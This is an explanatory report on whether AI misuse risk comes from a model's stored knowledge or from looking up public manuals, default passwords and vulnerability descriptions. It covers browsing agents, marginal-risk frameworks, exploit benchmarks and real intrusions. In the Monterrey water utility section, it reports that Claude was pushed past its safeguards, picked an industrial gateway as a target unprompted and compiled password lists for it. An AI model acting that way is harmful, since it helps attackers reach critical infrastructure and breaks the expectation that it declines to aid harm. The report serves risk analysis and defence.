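# Public documentation and AI agents: does misuse risk come from what a model knows or from what it can look up?

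## What is public documentation, and what changes when an AI agent can read it?

Public documentation is material anyone may read that explains how a system works. It includes heat pump manuals, default router settings, government notices about flaws in industrial controllers, network protocol specifications and the methods sections of biology papers. Nearly all of it exists to help people install, repair, connect or protect things. Some of it also helps people who want to break them, and security specialists were arguing about that long before language models existed.

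AI models can now search the web for public documentation and work through it in minutes for whoever is asking. The right remedy for misuse depends on whether the risk comes from facts a model learned in training or from its ability to look facts up. Deleting facts from a model doesn't stop it from fetching them from a public page, and a model that has already learned them will still have them after the page is taken down.

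### Why people publish these documents

Manufacturers publish manuals because buyers need them, as do the technicians who service the product years later. Manuals often include the defaults, meaning the settings or passwords a product ships with. According to *Risks of Default Passwords on the Internet*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), default passwords are typically identical across a vendor's systems or within a product line. They are meant for initial testing, installation and configuration, and many vendors recommend that customers change them before putting the system to work. If customers do, printing the password is sensible, because whoever sets up a new unit needs it to log in.

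Protocol descriptions exist so that equipment from different companies can work together. For example, an engineer who has the message format can make one company's controller operate another company's pump. Safety information, such as pressure limits and shutdown sequences, is public because people get hurt without it.

Security advisories announce weaknesses in products. One entry in the feed of CISA (2026) gives the affected version of an industrial device, a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and the type of flaw, which is a critical function that requires no authentication. Owners need these details to check whether their devices are at risk, but attackers can also use them to look for vulnerable devices. CISA judges that silence is worse, and together with the FBI, CISA (2024) urged makers of home and small-office routers to disclose vulnerabilities to help protect against hostile groups.

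Scientists publish methods so that others can check the work and build on it. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) credits open research with much of the rapid progress in robotics and asks what to do about dual-use research. The US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term "dual-use" in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction and also had peaceful purposes. In discussions of AI, the term usually applies more broadly to anything useful for both legitimate and harmful ends.

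### One page, two readers

A page in the manual for a pump controller might give the default password and show where to adjust the pressure limits. A maintenance engineer called out at night can use it to get the pump running again, and an intruder who has reached the controller over the internet can use the same page to do damage.

The page alone does not give an intruder access, though. According to CISA, an attacker needs both the password and network access, and the owner must have left the default in place, as some still do. In December 2025, attackers compromised operational technology (computers that control physical equipment) at renewable energy plants, a combined heat and power plant and a manufacturing company in Poland. CISA's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that they used default credentials to reach operator screens and remote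 control units, and that the weakness was not specific to any vendor. Logging in with default credentials does not require AI, although the attackers who targeted a Mexican water utility did have an AI model to help them.

A model faces the same ambiguity when somebody asks it a question. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who intends harm. The text doesn't reliably show the user's purpose, so a system that judges only the text must either refuse some legitimate users or help some dangerous ones. The paper proposes checking who the user is, through identity documents or professional certificates, before releasing sensitive answers. This is a conceptual framework that nobody had tested when the paper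 was published.

### Weights and context

A language model can draw a fact from its weights or from its context. The weights are the very large set of numbers that determine the model's output. Training adjusts these numbers, encoding a great many facts in them. Stored knowledge is what the model can state from its weights alone. The context is the text available to the model while it answers, such as the user's question, attached files and pages the model has fetched. Retrieval means finding outside documents and adding them to the context, without changing the weights.

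Facts stored in a model are available instantly, but they go out of date and models sometimes misremember them. A retrieved fact can be current and exact, down to a product's model number, if the search finds the right page. Developers design systems with this difference in mind. According to *Web search tool* in Claude Platform Docs, Anthropic's instructions for programmers, Claude models answer directly on established facts, mathematics and coding concepts, and search for recent events, current prices or details of particular products that may have changed.

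The two sources are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, illustrate this with a toy example about animals. A cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is also big and striped, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. Suppose a developer completely removes the concept "tiger" but keeps "big" and "striped" so that the model can still reason about zebras. If a user then describes a tiger in the prompt, the model can reason about tigers again. The paper doesn't test this argument, which depends on the model being good at learning from context, with an experiment. The argument also implies that a model can use a fetched page only if its weights already hold enough vocabulary and background to make sense of it.

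### How a browsing agent works

A browsing agent is a model that repeatedly searches, opens pages, reads them and decides what to do next. The agent in *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has just three operations. "Search" returns titles, addresses and short excerpts, "open" fetches a whole document, and "find" locates an exact phrase inside it.

Suppose a person asks an AI agent how to reset a dishwasher that froze after a power cut, and gives the model number. The agent searches for the model number and the word "reset", then opens the manufacturer's manual from the results, which adds the manual's text to its context. There it finds the instruction to hold down the start button for a few seconds. If the manual covers the right machine, the agent writes its answer, but if the manual is for an older series, the agent searches again with a narrower query, much as a person would.

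Li and colleagues write this process down compactly. At step *t* the model produces some reasoning rₜ and an action aₜ, both drawn from a distribution that depends on the whole history so far, Hₜ₋₁. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns an observation oₜ, for example the text of a page. The new history is then

Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ {(rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)}

and the loop runs again until the model stops calling tools and gives a final answer. So whatever the agent read at step 3 can influence what it searches for at step 40.

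The history also keeps growing, but a context has a fixed size. In one test in *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on an Arabic-centred model, the software deletes all earlier tool calls and results once the context reaches 95,000 tokens (word fragments), and the model then continues.

The length of the loop depends on the question. According to Claude Platform Docs, looking up a single fact takes one to three searches, and comparing several things takes ten or more. Some of the questions Li and colleagues used took over 100 tool calls. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the cost of processing the returned text.

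### Finding, reading, combining and acting

An agent's use of public documentation can involve finding a document, reading it, combining it with others, and acting on the result. Agents are better at some of these steps than others.

A page can be open to everyone and still take real effort to find. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web browsing in Korean, gave native speakers a time limit and let them use any ordinary search engine, but no AI assistants. Their accuracy was low on a sample of 30 verified questions, though the sample was small and people with unlimited time would have done better.

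Agents have become very good at finding information on the web. The best-known test is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard questions whose answers a model must find online. Li and colleagues list scores of 12.2% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 28.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, both models from 2025. By August 2026, the best score in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) was 91.2%, for the Chinese model Kimi K3. The scores are not strictly comparable because the software wrapped around each model differs, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Some of the improvement comes from training models to browse. Li and colleagues trained a fairly small model on records of successful searches, and its score on a version of the test with a fixed set of documents rose from 20.8% to 54.8%.

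Reading means extracting what matters from a page, including noticing when it describes the wrong machine. Combining means turning several incomplete documents into one usable answer, and agents have a much weaker record at it. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tested how well agents synthesise and organise what they find. Success rates were near zero in most categories, and the highest in any category was 12.0%. The models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken. The tasks also required agents to present their results in a finished form, so an agent could connect the facts and still fail. Even so, a high score for finding pages is poor evidence that an agent can do something complicated with them.

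An agent that can read instructions cannot necessarily carry them out. If it reads how to reset a dishwasher, a person still has to press the button unless someone has given the agent tools for acting, such as the ability to run programs or send commands to other machines.

Different safeguards affect different steps. A developer who builds on Claude can limit finding by capping the number of searches and listing the sites the model may or may not consult. Filters on inputs and outputs can stop some material from reaching the model or the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence, rates such filters very effective against misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks defeat them. Data filtering keeps chosen knowledge out of a model, and unlearning suppresses it afterwards, so both reduce what the model can add to the pages it reads. Sandboxing,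 which restricts what an agent can change in the outside world, limits acting but not the other three steps. Requiring a person to approve each consequential action also limits only acting, and the report warns that people tend to trust automated systems more than they should.

### Marginal risk, and where people disagree

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing means such as a search engine, and a harmful answer is alarming only in proportion to it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out an influential framework for assessing marginal risk in models whose weights anyone can download. An analyst using the framework names the threat, describes the risk and defences that exist without the model, shows evidence of what the model adds, considers how easily defenders could respond,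 and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

How much risk a model adds depends on the baseline. A model that repeats biological information from Wikipedia adds almost nothing compared with Wikipedia itself, but it may add a good deal for a person who would never have found or understood the article. The baseline also moves if each new model is compared only with the last one. Every release can then look acceptable because it is only slightly riskier, even as the total risk grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this problem.

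People who think misuse risk comes from what a model knows point out that some expertise is hard to find in writing. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, a practical skill that people normally learn in the lab. If a model's weights contain that skill, they argue, safeguards should target the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, ranks filtering training data among the most durable defences available, because a user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned.

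Tse and colleagues also concede that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it gets through retrieval or tools, which is decisive for those who locate the danger in retrieval. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even if dangerous knowledge were perfectly removed from a model, its inputs and outputs would still need filtering. The safety report adds that although the information may already be online, AI lets novices find it and put it in context faster than internet searches alone. On this view, an agent with modest stored knowledge and a good search tool could be more worrying than a knowledgeable model with no web access.

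Others doubt that either source adds much to a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues, who are usually cited for this view, take a narrower position. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated detection of software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people, but found the research insufficient to assess most other kinds of misuse. They also noted that access to information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack. Their assessment dates from February 2024, before agents could sustain a search over a hundred steps, so it cannot settle the question for the agents of 2026. The measurements needed to settle it remain scarce. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues reported that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with the tools people already have.

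## What has happened when attackers used AI with public manuals and defaults?

Controlled measurements may be scarce, but investigators have documented a few real attacks in which people used AI models together with manuals, default passwords or published flaws. Two accounts are detailed enough to examine step by step. One concerns an intrusion at a Mexican water utility in January 2026, and the other is a warning that five US agencies issued that August about attacks on industrial controllers.

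In an older case, from October 2024, OpenAI banned accounts that appeared to belong to CyberAv3ngers, a group with reported ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024), the account holders had used its models to research industrial control systems, default credentials and targets, and to get help with code. The group had carried out attacks without a model before. The Record notes that US law enforcement agencies had previously reported that it broke into American water systems with default usernames and passwords. OpenAI judged that its models had added only "limited, incremental capabilities" that people could already get from public tools without AI. It did not respond when The Record asked how it had reached that judgement.

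### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an unidentified person or small group broke into several Mexican government bodies and stole an enormous number of tax, voter and civil records. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, came across publicly accessible evidence of the campaign online, including long conversations between the attacker and Claude. Gambit published a first account in late February and a technical report on April 10, according to Live Science.

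One of the victims was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit asked Dragos, a company that specialises in securing industrial equipment, to examine that part of the campaign. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered files, most of them attack scripts written by an AI model. The attacker had Claude plan the intrusion and write and run the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and turn it into structured reports in Spanish.

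The attacker, already inside the utility's office network, gave Claude a broad instruction to survey the network and gather intelligence. During the survey, Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between control equipment and office computers and lets staff monitor and control machinery through a web page. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* stresses that the attacker had not asked Claude to look for industrial systems. Claude nevertheless worked out what the gateway was for, rated it highly because of its connection to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target.

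Claude found that the gateway's login page relied on a single password. It researched the vendor's documentation and other public resources, then compiled a list of default passwords and passwords specific to the victim. Two rounds of automated guessing failed, and the attacker moved on to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had breached the control network, and SecurityWeek reports that the attacker gained no view of the utility's industrial operations.

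### Which steps needed the manual?

The table sorts the reported steps into stored knowledge, retrieval, combination and action.

| Reported step | What it drew on | How certain is this? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the gateway and rating it a valuable target | Mostly stored knowledge, applied to what the network survey returned | Likely, since the attacker supplied no industrial background |
| Researching the vendor's documentation and other public resources | Retrieval | Certain, because investigators reported it directly |
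| Compiling default and victim-specific passwords into one list | Combination | Certain that Claude mixed the two kinds, uncertain whether each default came from a document or from memory |
| Trying the passwords | Action | Certain, and it failed |
| Writing and revising the attack software | Stored programming skill and combination | Uncertain how much Claude looked up, though the techniques were public |

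Public documentation mattered less here than Claude's ability to recognise the gateway. Claude recognised it before consulting the vendor's documentation, and that recognition changed the attacker's plans. Once people know which product they are facing, they can look up its default password, often within minutes. Someone who has never worked with industrial equipment would find it much harder to notice that one server among many provides a route towards the pumps.

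Even so, the order of events is only indirect evidence of stored knowledge. Login pages often display a product name or a short description, and a model needs less stored knowledge if the page describes what the product does. To separate the two sources, someone would have to repeat the survey with web access switched off and see whether Claude still picked out the gateway.

The step that relied most on documentation failed, but the attackers who targeted Poland's energy sector in December 2025 did get in with default credentials. The outcomes differed at least partly because of what the owners had done with their equipment, which a model can't look up in a manual.

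### What did the AI add?

Dragos concludes that current models don't provide any novel capability specific to industrial systems. In this intrusion, they made the attacker faster. Claude wrote the attacker's main program, a 17,000-line program with 49 modules built on publicly available techniques, and kept revising it as parts failed. A separate program for controlling compromised machines went from a basic version to one of professional quality in two days. Dragos estimates that Claude did days or weeks of development in hours. It also identified the industrial gateway within hours of entering the office network. These comparisons rest on the analysts' experience of how long such work normally takes, because there was no attacker working without AI to compare against.

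Dragos puts the matter more dramatically on the download page for its full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, where it says that the attacker had no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems and that "The AI provided it." Both statements can be true, because the information was new to this attacker but familiar to any control engineer. AI therefore seems to add little risk when the attacker is a specialist and considerably more when the attacker is an ordinary data thief. Dragos worries that data thieves far outnumber industrial specialists, and that AI will steer some of these thieves towards equipment they would otherwise have overlooked.

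Dragos sells industrial security, and the same download page advertises its monitoring platform. Its judgement that AI brought no new industrial capability is more believable because the company has little to gain by playing a threat down. Its other main conclusion is that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that utilities need monitoring inside their control networks. That may well be good advice, but it deserves more scrutiny because Dragos sells such monitoring. In Monterrey, the attacker got past the office network's defences but failed at the gateway's login, so prevention protected the industrial equipment.

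The Monterrey attacker found the gateway without specialised industrial knowledge but never got past the login, so we don't know whether the attacker and Claude could have done anything purposeful with the machinery behind it. The case therefore doesn't establish the broader claim that Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), that attackers no longer need such knowledge. Cybersecurity Dive also reports Gambit's finding that the attackers breached several of the campaign's other victims by manual methods, so AI was not essential even to the part of the campaign that succeeded.

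### The companies' responses

Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports Gambit's finding that Claude at first warned the user about apparent malicious intent, but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. An Anthropic representative confirmed that the attacker had kept trying until they got past the safeguards, and added that Claude still refused some demands during the campaign. The company also said that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, includes probes that can disrupt misuse.

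OpenAI also banned accounts, but its statement is harder to reconcile with the investigators' findings. It told Claims Journal that its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its usage policies. According to Gambit, the attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems and got advice on moving through networks and on which credentials particular systems required. Dragos also says the attacker regularly used GPT models to process the stolen data. One possible explanation is that OpenAI counted only the requests its systems had recognised as violations. A request to sort text into a table and summarise it in Spanish looks harmless unless the model can identify the text's source.

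Mexico's electoral institute had found no breach, the state of Jalisco denied that its systems had been breached, and the Monterrey utility did not immediately comment. The public account therefore depends on how two security companies, Gambit and Dragos, interpreted what the attacker left behind. Gambit also had a reason to want attention, because it announced $61 million in funding on the day it published its research. That doesn't make the files less real, but the number of victims remains unsettled. Gambit lists nine agencies, while Dragos lists 11 organisations plus the water utility.

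### The August 2026 advisory

On August 19, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency warned that attackers were preparing to strike Siemens S7 programmable logic controllers (PLCs). These widely used small industrial computers run equipment such as pumps, valves and motors. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the agencies describe an active campaign against controllers in the United States, mainly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The attackers are also targeting other kinds of controller (NSA, 2026).

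The agencies report that the attackers use AI to write attack scripts from "publicly available information" about the controllers, and disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. They look for devices that are reachable from the internet and have outdated software or weak protection, including devices that still use their default authentication settings. The agencies think the attackers are probably doing long-term reconnaissance, refining their tools and learning how target sites work so that they can cause disruption later. They believe AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make such tools, but they don't measure either reduction.

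Siemens, which makes the controllers, replied that the advisory described no new vulnerability. That fits the agencies' wording, which attributes the danger to known vulnerabilities, misconfigurations and other existing weaknesses. The measures they recommend are also familiar, starting with listing the devices in use, installing security patches and keeping controllers off the internet.

The agencies attribute script-writing to AI more plainly than any other step in the advisory. This step is mainly combination, because a working script has to bring together facts about the controller, published flaws and existing open-source code, but it also draws on the programming skill stored in the model. Finding exposed devices is a kind of retrieval, but the attackers use commercial services that catalogue machines on the internet, and the agencies do not report that an AI model ran those searches.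 Logging in to a controller and reading or changing its memory are actions, and a script can carry them out without a model, so a safeguard that monitors the model would have to catch the attacker during script-writing.

The advisory does not specify where the "publicly available information" came from. The model may have learned it in training, which is plausible for controllers whose older versions have been on sale for decades. A browsing agent may have fetched it while working on the script. Or a person may have gathered the documents and pasted them into the prompt. The agencies note that attackers "can easily collect public information about vulnerabilities" and then act on it with AI-generated scripts. The source matters for choosing a remedy, because an attacker who supplies the documents by hand gets around both unlearning and limits on web access.

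The advisory appeared during a run of attacks on utilities. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes intrusions that altered water pressure in some American towns and led officials to issue precautionary advice to boil water. The type of controller in the advisory played a key role in these attacks, but that doesn't establish that AI-written scripts caused the disruption, and the advisory lists only potential effects. The article also cites a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers had forced a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, without affecting the country's wider supply. Outsiders did not know which devices the hackers had reached.

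Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, another industrial security firm, told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain the devices or pore over technical manuals before they could target them. If he is right, the equipment was protected by the tedium of reading manuals that were always available. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that researchers have begun to test this sort of help on industrial controllers in the laboratory, but the agencies' evidence from the field doesn't show how much reading the AI saved.

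### Cases since Monterrey

Investigators often have much less evidence than Gambit did. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an intrusion at a Mexican transport organisation in April 2026. The same campaign affected federal ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The researchers inferred part of the AI use from a series of numbered scripts, each correcting the failures of the last. They also found a chat program for language models on a server belonging to the attackers, which strengthens the inference. But programmers also number their failed attempts when they work without AI, and investigators can't tell from the scripts whether a model remembered a command or looked it up.

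An AI developer can see more of what happens on its own service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that the attacks relied on familiar methods (stolen credentials, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing), but one person could now handle dozens of victims in parallel, and some breaches took only two or three hours. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

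Anthropic makes a stronger claim than Dragos about unfamiliar systems. It writes that with AI, "unique and obscure configurations are made clear and exploitable", and that owners can no longer count on their equipment being too unusual for an attacker to bother with. In one theft from a software provider, Claude helped the attacker identify, understand and use the interfaces through which other programs log in and exchange data. Companies commonly publish instructions for such interfaces because outside developers need them. Anthropic doesn't distinguish what Claude read during the theft from what it had learned in training. Attackers extorting an energy company claimed they could remotely control the charging current of car chargers in customers' homes, but they had reason to exaggerate.

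In one of the more technically ambitious operations, a Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic believes was based in Changsha set agents to search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. The agents analysed the products' software and, as a distinct step, looked up notes from their earlier work and published demonstrations of previous flaws. They then wrote attack code and tested it on copies of the products in a laboratory. One of these workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The agents used published material as a starting point for discovering things that no public document contained, which goes well beyond anything reported from Monterrey. This is a reason not to extend Dragos's finding about industrial systems to AI-assisted hacking in general.

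Anthropic found that humans were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. Giving AI more autonomy made operations cheaper and faster but did not reliably make them more harmful. In several of the most serious compromises, a person directed every step.

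## How much of an agent's ability comes from what it stores, and how much from what it looks up?

Laboratory researchers can separate what a model remembers from what it looks up better than investigators of real attacks can, because they control what the model reads and can choose questions whose answers it has never seen. In most experiments so far, they have varied only the documents the model is given. A short public description accounted for nearly all of the model's success in one experiment, but made no clear difference in another that used a much stronger model.

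### Four cells

To separate the effects of stored knowledge and retrieval, a researcher needs success rates from four situations. The model either has the relevant knowledge in its weights or lacks it, and in each case it works either with or without access to outside documents.

| | No documents | Documents available |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge removed | Y₀₀ | Y₀₁ |
| Knowledge present | Y₁₀ | Y₁₁ |

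The effect of retrieval is the difference across a row. It can be larger or smaller for a model that already has the knowledge, so there are two versions of it:

R₀ = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀ (knowledge removed)

R₁ = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ (knowledge present)

The effect of stored knowledge is the difference down a column:

K₀ = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀ (no documents)

K₁ = Y₁₁ − Y₀₁ (documents available)

The interaction measures how much one effect changes when the other ingredient is present:

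I = R₁ − R₀ = K₁ − K₀ = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

Suppose a model answers questions about resetting dishwashers. Without stored knowledge of the machines, it gets 5% right closed-book and 85% right with the manual. With stored knowledge, it gets 70% and 90%. Stored knowledge therefore adds 65 percentage points closed-book (K₀) but only 5 with the manual (K₁), so the interaction (K₁ − K₀) is −60 points. Knowledge and manual are substitutes here, because either one is enough to answer most questions. A positive interaction would mean they are complements, as when a model needs background knowledge to understand a page.

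The total gain from having both stored knowledge and search is Y₁₁ − Y₀₀ = K₀ + R₀ + I. Unless I is zero, part of this gain comes from the combination, so nobody can say exactly how much comes from each source. Splitting I equally is a reasonable convention, and it means attributing (K₀ + K₁)/2 to stored knowledge. The separate effects are more useful for choosing a safeguard. K₁ is the relevant effect when deleting knowledge from a model that can search, and R₁ is the relevant effect when taking search away from an ordinary model.

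"Documents available" can also mean either that the researcher gives the agent the right page or that the agent has to find it with a search tool. The first setup tests only how well the agent reads, while the second also tests how well it searches, and scores are usually lower when it has to search.

### What spoils the tests

The row without knowledge is the hard one to fill. The simplest way is to ask about something that appeared after the model's cutoff, the date at which its training data end. With older public material, the model may have seen the answers in training, a problem called contamination. This inflates its closed-book score and makes documents look less useful than they are. *PatchBench* (2026) raises this worry about an earlier test of 300 repairs to real security flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of them on a budget of $5 each, but the flaws were public, and the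 model may have reproduced some of the developers' own repairs from memory.

Researchers can look for contamination by comparing a model's success on flaws from before and after its training cutoff. *CyberGym* (2025), a test built from 1,507 old flaws in open-source software, did this for four models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.5% of the later ones, and GPT-5 and o4-mini also did about equally well on both. GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but GPT-4.1 was tested on only 142 later flaws, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

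OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a browser component. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, warns that exposure to old flaws may have inflated this score. In one task, Astra had the description of a flaw and its fix but failed to produce a working attack. It then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that one.

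OpenAI therefore assembled 20 more recently published flaws, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. Astra scored 39.0% on the new set, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, compared with 78.5% on the old set. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the original test gives partial credit for progress, whereas OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of complete success. The newer flaws may also be harder.

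Deliberately removing knowledge from a model avoids the problem of dates, but the knowledge may only be hidden. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes making a model unlearn a mathematical theorem and then testing whether it can prove the theorem again from basic axioms. The researcher would have to remove the theorem, its paraphrases, the intermediate results that lead to it, and any chain of facts from which the model could piece it together. Some unlearning methods only stop a model from stating a fact, and a little further training or a suitable prompt can bring the fact back. A retrieved document might do the same, and researchers would then mistake knowledge the model had already stored for knowledge it gained from the document.

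Yang suggests several checks, including paraphrased questions, deliberate attempts to recover the removed knowledge, and a test on unrelated subjects. The test on unrelated subjects matters because unlearning done badly can damage a model generally, which makes the missing knowledge look more important than it was. The paper is a proposal and contains no experiments. Others have since tested unlearned models with tools, and the Deep Ignorance project gave an open-book test to models trained on filtered data, but those results mainly concern whether removing knowledge works as a safeguard.

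Guessing is easier to deal with. If a model can really answer a share t of multiple-choice questions and guesses blindly among m options on the rest, its expected score is

p = t + (1 − t)/m

On a multiple-choice test with m options per question, subtracting one cell's score from another's cancels the baseline from guessing but leaves every difference at 1 − 1/m of its true size. With four options, a true effect of 40 points looks like 30. One virology test that OpenAI uses makes guessing much harder, because the model must select all the true statements and none of the false ones from a list of four to ten. In tests of coding or hacking, researchers can run what the model wrote and see if it works.

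Small samples are a harder problem to fix, especially for the interaction, because its estimate combines the chance errors of all four cells. With 50 separate questions per cell and success rates near one half, its standard error is about 14 points, so only a very large interaction could be distinguished from chance.

### Coding with and without the documentation

Software libraries are a harmless subject for studying how useful documents are. A library is a collection of ready-made functions that programmers use in their own code. Its documentation describes what each function does and what inputs it takes, usually with an example.

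In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 1,017 functions from four relatively little-used Python libraries. For each function, they took a short program, removed the line that used the function, and told the model what output the program should produce. Each model had to write the missing line, first with no documentation, then with five pages found by a keyword search, and finally with exactly the right page.

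The researchers repeated the experiment with 139 functions from Pandas, a data library that more than five million code files on the site GitHub use. The corresponding figure for Ibis, one of the little-used libraries, is about 15,000. Ibis also handles data, so the two make a rough four-cell table, with familiarity standing in for stored knowledge. These are the average pass rates of the four models:

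| | No documentation | Right page supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis (less stored knowledge) | 19.3% | 74.2% |
| Pandas (more stored knowledge) | 56.3% | 91.0% |

The documentation page added 54.9 points for Ibis (R₀) and 34.7 for Pandas (R₁). Familiarity with the library added 37.0 points without the page (K₀) and 16.8 with it (K₁), an interaction of −20.2. So the page replaced more than half of the advantage from familiarity. When the models had to work from search results, the gains fell to 37.7 points for Ibis and 23.8 for Pandas. Sometimes the search missed the right page, and sometimes it returned similar functions and the model picked the wrong one.

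But the two libraries differ in more than fame, and a model that already gets 56% right has less room to improve. The pages were also unusually helpful, because the example on each one included the line the model had to write. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test with 133 functions from another of the libraries, Ivy, where the example showed a different use of the function. The right page still raised pass rates, from 41–56% to 66–83%. All four models did even better when the researchers deleted the example, two of them by more than 10 points. The models had often copied the example even though their task was different.

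Documentation generally helps most with less commonly used libraries, according to the survey of earlier work in *DeepGroundRepair* (2026). One method in that survey fetches documentation only if the function the model tries to use doesn't seem to exist, or if the model's confidence is low. But models can also make mistakes with common functions. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) gives an example in which a model passed a frequently used cloud-computing function an input that the function doesn't accept.

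### Known flaws with and without the description

Most publicly known software flaws have a short description in a catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Researchers have used these descriptions, or similar ones, to test how much an agent gains from being told about a flaw. All the tests below used isolated copies of the software.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 up to five attempts at each of 15 flaws. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested three agent programs built on GPT-4o on 40 critical flaws in web applications, again with up to five attempts. The agents in *CyberGym* had an easier goal, since they only had to trigger the flaw, not gain anything from it.

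The newest test, *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), gave agents the vulnerable and repaired versions of compiled programs, without the human-readable source code or web search. The researchers ran the main experiments with the models' safeguards switched off, so the results show the models' ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

| Test | Model | Flaws | Success without description | Success with description | Average cost |
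|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | 15 | 7% | 87% | $3.52 per attempt |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 40 | up to 13% | up to 25% | $0.60 to $1.70 per task |
| *CyberGym* | GPT-4.1 | 1,507 | 3.5% | about 9% | about $2 per task |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | 50 | 24% | 20% | about $28 per task |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | Kimi K3 | 50 | 0% | 2% | about $38 per task |

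The 2024 result is the most dramatic, and memory is unlikely to explain it. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's cutoff, and the model exploited nine of those when it had the description. Fang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. But without the description, it identified the right flaw a third of the time and exploited only one of the five it found, so the description must have helped with exploiting flaws as well as finding them. The agent also had a web search tool, so the experiment shows the value of being given the right text but is a poor guide to what an agent gains from search.

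Zhu and colleagues report their main result inconsistently. The figures in the table come from their results section, but their abstract gives 13% as the highest overall success rate, so the description may have helped less than the table suggests. One of their three agent programs did better without the description, and sometimes found an easier flaw than the one described. By September 2026 this test had become too easy to be informative, and OpenAI stopped using it.

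In *CyberGym*, GPT-4.1 triggered 3.5% of the flaws without a description of them. The rate was the same for the 142 flaws from after its cutoff, so it probably relied little on memory for these successes. Adding the crash location to the description, and then the repair, raised its success rate well above the rate with the description alone. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), uses 920 flaws and follows the agent's work from discovering a flaw to repairing it.

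By late 2026, giving an agent a description of the flaw no longer made a reliable difference, at least in the tests by Wijayadi and colleagues. GPT-5.6 exploited 12 of 50 flaws without the description and 10 with it. With the description, the share of flaws it triggered fell from 90% to 86%, while Kimi K3's share rose from 64% to 70%. These changes are small enough to be luck. In a separate check on 20 flaws, GPT-5.6 exploited 11.7% with a single attempt and 25% with three.

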